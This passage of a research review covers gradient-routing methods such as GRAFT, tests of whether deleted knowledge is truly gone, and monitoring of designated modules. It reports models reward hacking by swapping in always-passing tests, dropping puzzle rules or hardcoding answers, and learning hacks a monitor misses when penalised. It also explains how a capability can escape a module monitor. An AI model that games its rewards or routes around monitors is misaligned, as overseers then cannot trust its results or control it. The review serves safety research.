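The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle from *Countdown-Code* (2026). In one example, the model has to reach 98 using the numbers 44, 19 and 35 once each. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test that checks the answer, and it earns the full reward if the answer passes that test. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. The monitor caught every test that always passed and no other kind of cheating.

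Ward and colleagues report these rates of reward hacking, counting all types:

| Model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model completely stopped using tests that always pass and learned to remove the rule about the numbers instead. A developer who knew only about the first trick could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

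In the version without routing, both adapters learned from every attempt, and Ward and colleagues still deleted one of them. The resulting model solved puzzles about as well as the GRAFT model but cheated far more often. So neither the deletion nor the anchor task alone can explain the GRAFT model's low rate of cheating.

In up to 38% of its attempts before deletion, the GRAFT model used tests that always pass. After deletion, the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's in a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible (19 points in an appendix comparison). Training on just the anchor task, a set of programming problems, improved puzzle solving only slightly.

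This is a strong result, but it does not show that GRAFT can delete hacks that the monitor misses, because the model never learned any. The model could get the full reward with a test that always passes, and nothing discouraged it from doing so, so other tricks had no advantage. The forget adapter had to hold only this one trick, which the monitor always caught.

Some evidence suggests that the adapter learned more than this one trick. On programming problems with a similar two-file format, the model cheated in 39.6% of attempts before the adapter was deleted and 9.9% afterward, compared with 11.5% for the base model. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its program, a method it could not have learned from the puzzles. But in four of five other versions of the prompts, the adapter hardly changed the rate of cheating, and deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7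 points.

### Hacks that the monitor misses

Six smaller experiments with SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, are a better test of undetected cheating. In one, the model answers simple questions about objects. On questions about color, it gets an extra 0.1 reward for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor misses answers in which "indeed" is the only one of these words. With a penalty, the model learned to say that a banana is "indeed" yellow.

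Ward and colleagues could not find good anchor tasks for such a small model. Instead, they trained on the same task with only the retain adapter switched on and penalized flagged answers. The final models therefore had some training against the monitor, though much less than in the comparison runs with a penalty.

GRAFT produced less cheating than any other method and improved overall performance across the intended tasks. In some experiments, the model used undetected hacks throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still removed them. Even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the hacks it could recognize, GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably. However, its models often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty.

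GRAFT's results can depend heavily on which hacks the monitor misses. In an addition task with the same four words, Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor caught with those it missed, and GRAFT's final model cheated about 60% of the time. Before the swap, the monitor could recognize about four-fifths of the hacks that the untrained model produced by chance. The swap probably left it with far fewer examples to send to the forget adapter. The same change did little harm in two other tasks.

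### A 32-billion-parameter coding agent

Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to supervised training, in which a model imitates existing examples. They trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other AI models carrying out multi-step programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of those had labels. The labeled recordings trained only the forget adapter, and almost all the rest trained both adapters. A random 1% of the unlabeled recordings served as the anchor data, even though some contained hacks.

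They tested the models on 99 new tasks whose grading programs had known weaknesses. In one version of the test, the prompt explicitly told the model to exploit those weaknesses:

| Model | Reward hacking when told to hack |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | about 30% |
| Trained after perfect filtering | about 30% |
| GRAFT without routing | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

The GRAFT model always tried to solve the task without hacking, and it succeeded about as often as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. The filtered-data model hacked as often as the original model, possibly because filtering kept hacking out of its training data but did not train it to stop following instructions to hack.

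It is less clear why GRAFT brought hacking below the original level. The forget adapter may have pushed the model toward hacking during training, so the retain adapter learned to push the other way to imitate the honest recordings. That opposing push would remain after the forget adapter was deleted. Ward and colleagues did not test this explanation. They point out that ignoring the instruction may be undesirable, since a developer might have good reason to ask a model to look for weaknesses in a test.

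Without the instruction to hack, GRAFT's advantage mostly disappeared. Nearly every method kept hacking below about 5%, including GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method, and even for a single model, zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 3%. Labels were also missing at random, which makes the test easier, as it did for GRAM.

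### Why undetected hacks might disappear

Undetected hacks earn a high reward and train both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it might not.

One possible explanation is that training puts less pressure on the model to find undetected hacks. If the model already earns the full reward with a detectable hack, a new hack scores no higher than the group's average. This explanation fits the arithmetic experiment well, but it cannot explain the coding experiment, where the examples were fixed in advance, or the small tasks in which the model kept using undetected hacks.

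Undetected hacks may also cause smaller updates, because the forget adapter may already make related hacks likely when both adapters are on. In a choice between two answers, the gradient from reinforcing one of them is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. If the forget adapter raises the probability of an undetected hack from 10% to 90%, 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the retain adapter learns much less from the hack.

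The remaining possibility is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update because it already has features useful for hacking. The evidence for this is weak. In exploratory tests on small tasks, gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the two adapters, whereas they did between designated and other weights in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model.

GRAFT did outperform a method that trained the forget adapter first, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the unlabeled recordings. A frozen adapter can make updates smaller but cannot absorb anything, so this method's worse results suggest that smaller updates don't fully explain GRAFT's results. However, GRAFT's forget adapter also kept getting better at producing hacks during training, which could have made the updates even smaller.

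### Asking for the behavior during training

Several rival methods also encourage bad behavior during training and then remove the encouragement. Inoculation prompting trains the model on prompts with an added instruction that asks for or permits the behavior, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to associate cheating with the instruction. Preventative steering adds a steering vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. The vector is the average difference between the activations when the model cheats and when it does not.

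Both are simpler than GRAFT because they need no monitor during training. In the arithmetic experiment, they reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and models trained with them solved fewer puzzles than models trained with GRAFT. But when Ward and colleagues changed the environment so that only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. The model could still earn rewards for honest solutions on the other half. GRAFT's advantage may therefore be greatest when cheating is possible on every prompt.

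Other tests of inoculation prompting also give mixed results. In *Countdown-Code*, it almost eliminated hacking in two models. In the coding tasks of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the models still hacked 23.3% to 45.1% of the time, depending on the system prompt.

Another weakness is that a user can type the instruction back in. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on examples of bad advice. After plain inoculation prompting on reckless sports advice, typing the instruction or a close variant made 44% of one model's answers to unrelated questions harmful. With a newer version of the method that mixes in clean examples, 32% were still harmful. Africa and Holmes propose using a new token as the instruction and removing it from the released model so that users cannot type it. This greatly reduced the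 problem in their main tests, but the trait stays in the weights and returns when the developer restores the token.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a LoRA adapter that already produces the unwanted trait. The developer freezes this adapter while training the rest, then removes it. Across nine setups, this suppressed the trait better on average than inoculation prompting, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. GRAFT differs mainly in that its forget adapter learns during the same training run, so it can learn hacks that the developer did not know about when the run began.

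### What deletion takes with it

Africa and Holmes also ran GRAFT on their models, in a test by researchers who had not developed it. In one task, the training examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports but also included historical background, which the model was supposed to keep providing. Africa and Holmes scored the danger of the advice from 0 to 1 and counted how many answers included the background:

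| Model | Danger, ordinary training | Danger, GRAFT | Background, ordinary training | Background, GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.89 | 0.08 | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 94.5% | 12.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.43 | 0.11 | 49.5% | 75.7% |

GRAFT produced the least dangerous advice of all the methods tested. It was also hard to undo with prompts. In an automated search for prompts that would bring back the bad advice, at most 2.5% of the GRAFT models' answers were both dangerous and believable, compared with up to 70.5% with the removable token on Gemma.

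But on Gemma, GRAFT also removed most of the historical background. The harmful examples contained background too, and they trained only the forget adapter, which the developer deletes. Unflagged examples train both adapters, so some of the background they teach may also end up in the forget adapter. With the removable token, 89.2% of Gemma's answers kept the background.

Africa and Holmes found GRAFT difficult to tune. Every Gemma run failed at the original learning rate, so they chose a new one for each model. GRAFT then failed in three of 17 further combinations of task and model. In one, training failed. In another, the forget adapter did not hold the unwanted behavior. In the third, the model wrote nonsense after the forget adapter was deleted. They had labeled every harmful example, so these tests don't measure how well GRAFT works when a monitor misses some of them.

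GRAFT can also fail if the model cheats so often that it rarely attempts the task honestly. In one version of a sorting task, Ward and colleagues made it hard for the model to tell when copying the unsorted list would earn a reward. The model copied the list on every prompt, so training had no honest attempts to reinforce. GRAFT couldn't fix this because it leaves the rewards unchanged. A penalty removed the incentive for some of the cheating and led to slightly better sorting.

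The choice between GRAFT and a penalty therefore depends on how likely the model is to exploit the monitor. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties led to undetected cheating, and they did not measure how common this is in practice. Their monitors followed simple rules, while companies may use language models as monitors. A developer with several monitors could also combine the methods, using the hardest monitors to fool to apply penalties and the others for routing.

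### Routing without labels

GRAFT still needs a monitor that can recognize some of the cheating. A blog post cited by Ward and colleagues describes an attempt to do without one, using a 4-billion-parameter model and programming problems. The author calculated a steering vector from pairs of honest and cheating solutions, hoping to use it to decide which attempts should train which adapter.

The vector seemed to identify hacks in an early test, but a vector based on vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The hacks in that test came from outside the model, so they were easy to tell apart from the model's own attempts. When the model produced its own hacks, the vector was not precise enough to identify them.

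The author then used the vector only to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, so that one began closer to cheating and the other closer to honest work. Both adapters learned from every attempt. Deleting the first adapter after training lowered the rate of hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%. With the vector reversed, the final model hacked about 22% of the time and solved slightly fewer problems. The difference is small, so it is unclear how much of the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

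## Testing whether a behavior is really where it was put

A large drop after deletion, like the one in the experiment without labels, does not prove that the deleted weights held the behavior.

To show that designated parameters hold a behavior, a developer must show that the model relies on them for that behavior and that the rest of the network can't produce it without them. The second condition matters most for removing the behavior. Monitoring the designated parameters for signs of the behavior also requires the model to rely on them.

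### Doubts from ordinarily trained networks

Many of the reasons for doubt come from networks whose developers did not choose where behaviors or facts were stored, so researchers had to search for them afterward. In one search method, causal tracing, a researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the embeddings of the first few words. In one example, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The researcher then copies the original activations from a few neighboring layers into the noisy run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those layers seem to carry the fact.

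In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing helps in choosing which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, stated correctly, and tried to overwrite each one by changing a single MLP layer. One edit was meant to make the model place a Madrid university in Sweden. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer normally edited, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there most clearly. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing facts than for replacing them.

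Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry the fact, even if it doesn't show where changing the weights would alter the answer.

Deletion can mislead too, because the rest of the network may compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer. When they replaced the output of an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the score more than before. Some late MLPs normally lower the score, and these lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together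 restored about 70% of the lost score. Deleting a layer that contributes 10 points to an answer's score might therefore lower the score by only 3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families, on ordinary training text, when they deleted single attention heads. The effect was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes raised the score above its original value. Part of the cause is that transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before the final prediction. Suppose one head adds 3 to the stream in one direction, another adds 4 at right angles to it, and the network divides both by their combined length, which is 5. The second head's contribution is then 0.8. Without the first head, the length is 4 and the second head's contribution rises to 1, even though its output is still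 4.

A deleted concept can also come back with further training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to mark the names of people, places and organizations in text. They deleted the half of the neurons most associated with place names, then retrained the models on the task. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the overall score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 (1 is perfect) and returned to 0.915 after two passes through the data. The concept reappeared mostly in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts. One neuron that used to respond to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began to respond to "Damascus".

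This quick recovery is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it sounds, because the model took only three passes to learn the task originally and two to regain most of it. A control experiment also raises doubts about the search method. In another small model, DistilGPT2, deleting the place-name neurons lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting equally many random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues use this control to argue that the quick recovery is specific to deleting concept neurons, but it also means that the neurons their search ranked highest in DistilGPT2 mattered less to the task than random ones.

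### What changes when the developer chooses the location

A developer who imposes a behavior's location during training doesn't have to search for it afterward. Boglioni and colleagues point out that research on ordinary models tends to be circular. If researchers use one search method to locate a fact and then grade another method against that location, they learn only whether the two methods agree. In the LACUNA models, gradient masks determined in advance which weights could learn each fictional person's data, so the researchers could check unlearning methods against a known location.

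Each method's score was the probability that a random weight inside the mask showed more sign of editing than a random weight outside it. A score of 0.5 means the method did not favor the right weights. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the best of three existing methods, while a method that was given the mask scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses in the model's answers almost as well as the method with the mask.

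So the doubt raised by Hase and colleagues still applies to locations chosen in training, because even when a fact is stored in known weights, changes to other weights can suppress it. The same problem limits freezing as a protection for safe behavior. It matters less for removal, where the developer deletes the weights that hold the knowledge instead of looking for a convenient place to intervene.

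Compensation is also still possible. The rescaling effect doesn't depend on how the network learned, and the other weights can contain a backup if they learned from the forget data too. Gradient routing reduces that risk by preventing labeled forget examples from updating those weights, but unlabeled examples can still update them, and so can some labeled ones in GRAM. Compensation doesn't invalidate a test of removal, because the tester measures the reduced network after it has compensated, which is also the network users would get. It mainly undermines the reverse inference, that a small drop means the deleted weights held little.

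Any network that can still learn will relearn a deleted subject if someone trains it on enough text. Cloud and colleagues hoped that choosing the location in advance would avoid the quick recovery seen after pruning. A fair test would compare how quickly the network relearns the subject with how quickly a network that never had the knowledge learns it.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) describes an experiment that varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods, models with less overlap between wanted and unwanted knowledge consistently lost less of the wanted knowledge. This supports the general idea of separating knowledge during training, which may help more than knowing where the knowledge is.

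### Deletion, random deletion and reattachment

Two toy networks show what deletion can prove. Each can answer five questions, and an answer's strength runs from 0 to 1. In the storage network, the designated weights hold a separate number for each question:

strength of answer i = dᵢ

In the switch network, the other weights hold the answers and a single designated weight s turns them on:

strength of answer i = s × rᵢ

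All the numbers start at 1. Deleting the designated weights lowers every answer to 0 in both networks. But the switch network still contains all five answers, and an attacker can recover them just by raising s again. A drop after deletion therefore shows only that the model needed the designated weights, not that they stored the knowledge.

Deleting weights can also lower a score by damaging the network in general, so testers delete an equal number of random weights for comparison. If only deleting the designated weights weakens the behavior, the effect is specific to them. This test is too easy to pass when the random weights contribute little to processing the relevant text, as with the random experts in the REX experiments. A better control is to train the same network without routing and delete the same part of it. The deleted part then has the same size and position in both networks,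 so a difference in the result must come from the routing. Cloud and colleagues used this control for the extra neurons in their forest-story model, and Ward and colleagues used it for GRAFT's forget adapter.

Putting the designated weights back provides no new evidence if the rest of the network has stayed the same, because it restores the original model. It is more informative when the rest has changed or never had the knowledge. The LoRA adapters in the GRAM experiments are close to an ideal case. Their frozen core was trained only on general data, so any improvement from attaching an adapter must come from the adapter's training, although the adapter may still rely on general knowledge in the core.

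The switch network also passes this test if the tester puts s back into the network it came from. To detect this, the tester has to put s into a network that never learned the answers, where s would have nothing to turn on.

### Looking for knowledge in the remaining network

Another test is to train a decoder on the remaining network's activations, as Cloud and colleagues did with their digit certificates. If the decoder succeeds, the activations contain enough information for the task, but this doesn't prove leakage. The decoder may rely on general features, as with the digits that the encoder had never seen. The tester should therefore train the same kind of decoder on a network that never saw the forget data, and compare how well the two decoders perform.

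A decoder's failure is even harder to interpret. A stronger decoder might succeed, and a network can also hold a fact in its weights without computing it for the test prompts. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, where simple classifiers trained on the treated models' activations do not recover the hidden answers with high accuracy, but jailbreaks can still extract the information. Activations show what a network is currently computing, but an attacker can change the weights to make it compute something else.

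### Relearning with a baseline

Counting the steps a model needs to relearn a subject comes closer to measuring what an attacker can do. But the fine-tuning used in the test teaches the subject again. Some defenses are also designed to slow fine-tuning, so a model could pass the test while keeping everything it knew.

The toy networks show why Deeb and Roger test on held-out facts instead. In the switch network, training on four of the questions raises s, which also restores the fifth answer. In the storage network, the same training restores four separate numbers and leaves the fifth at 0. So held-out facts come back only if the unlearning blocked access to them without removing them.

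For their main tests, they applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others, trying several learning rates and keeping the one that recovered the most accuracy. For knowledge from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy after every method, as long as unlearning had not reduced accuracy on other material by more than 5%. Lucky guesses account for part of that figure, since the questions are multiple-choice. But if the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, recovering 88% of that means scoring about 53%, which is still four-fifths of the way from chance (25%) to the original score.

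Facts the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning before the unlearning seemed harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Tests with invented facts, which are popular because they give the researcher full control, may therefore make removal look more robust than it is. LACUNA could have this problem to some degree, because its models learned the fictional data in extra training after ordinary pretraining. Its recovery test otherwise follows a similar logic. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data about other people, then prompted them up to 200 times for each forgotten profile.

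For a field such as virology, where facts are hard to separate, the best available test compares the reduced model with a model trained on filtered data. If the reduced model relearns no faster than a filtered model of similar general ability, then whatever knowledge remains gives an attacker little advantage, at least for the amount and kind of data in the test. The evidence that Shilov and colleagues collected on Wikipedia biology is good by this measure, since their reduced model relearned about as slowly as the filtered ones. But if hazardous text slipped through the filter, both models may have learned from it, and equal relearning speeds would show only that deletion did as well as filtering, not that the knowledge was absent.

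In all of these tests, a successful recovery is conclusive, but a failed one doesn't prove that no attack would work, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Deeb and Roger therefore say only that accuracy close to guessing means there is probably little information left.

### Monitoring the activity of a module

A developer might also leave the designated weights in place and monitor their activity. Cloud and colleagues suggest, in their discussion and in an appendix on AI safety, that strong activity in a module with a known function could show when a model is using a sensitive capability. A company could then restrict who may use that capability. Cloud and colleagues describe no experiment that tests this.

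The idea has become more attractive as other forms of monitoring have weakened. AI companies rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. They want a signal that a model can't hide without losing much of the ability it is hiding.

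The proposed network has three stages. A general "commander" does most of the planning and passes each token to one or more modules, which include a harmless general module and specialists in subjects such as virology and hacking. An "interpreter" then combines the results into an output. The commander also has labeled experts for behaviors such as deception, long-term planning and avoiding detection. A monitor records which parts are active for each token. It would focus on unusual combinations, such as heavy use of the virology module together with the deception experts, and could respond by switching off a module or blocking the model's access to tools.

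Looking for combinations is sensible because activity in a virology module mostly indicates the topic, and a vaccine researcher's requests would also activate it. But the signal for intent may be noisy too. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that deception experts could be active for innocent reasons, such as when a model judges whether something it reads online is true. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, even a monitor that flags only 1% of harmless requests would raise about a hundred false alarms for every dangerous request.

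Watts and Sokol have not built the network. They propose to start with a small model and synthetic tasks, and to check whether module activity reveals the use of a capability better than the model's output does when there is no written reasoning. The closest existing system is *RouteScan* (2026), which estimates how risky a request is from how a mixture-of-experts model distributes its work. It uses hardware measurements taken while the model processes the prompt, and has no access to the text of the prompt or the response. Watts and Sokol cite it as a successful demonstration of the general idea. But the experts in such models specialized on their own during training, and a detector can learn which activity patterns accompany harmful requests without anyone knowing what a given expert does. *RouteScan* therefore doesn't test whether a designated module's activity reveals the use of its capability.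 Its measurements also stop once the model has processed the prompt, so they can't show what the model does later in a long task.

With gradient routing, it is also hard to define when a module is active. Because the whole network can still run on every prompt, a designated module may add something to the output for almost any text. The developer could measure the size of that contribution, but McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct contribution to an answer was a poor guide to the effect of removing it, except in the last layers. The developer could measure the module's effect more directly by running the prompt with and without it and comparing the answers, but this would take roughly twice as much computation.

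Monitoring a module would fail most seriously if the capability also existed outside it. GRAM models, for example, kept much of their ability to predict cybersecurity text without the cybersecurity module, so a monitor on that module could miss anything the model can do with the remaining knowledge. A model might also assemble a dangerous skill from harmless ones, such as general chemistry and planning, without using the specialist module. Watts and Sokol think this would usually be harder for a model than using the module it was trained to use, which seems plausible if the model has no reason to avoid the module. In that case, some leakage may be less of a problem for monitoring than for deletion, because a backup of the capability in the core does no harm as long as the model keeps using the module.

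Training could change that, because a model penalized whenever the monitor raises an alarm may learn to do the same work elsewhere. For this reason, Watts and Sokol advise developers never to train on the monitor's readings. They also propose a stress test in which the developer penalizes use of a labeled expert and checks whether the skill disappears or moves. They expect the skill to degrade, but even without such a penalty, reinforcement learning might gradually shift skills out of their modules.

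Before anyone relies on the monitor, the developer can estimate this blind spot by deleting the module and testing the model on a set of dangerous tasks. If the model still completes a task, it could also complete that task without triggering the monitor.
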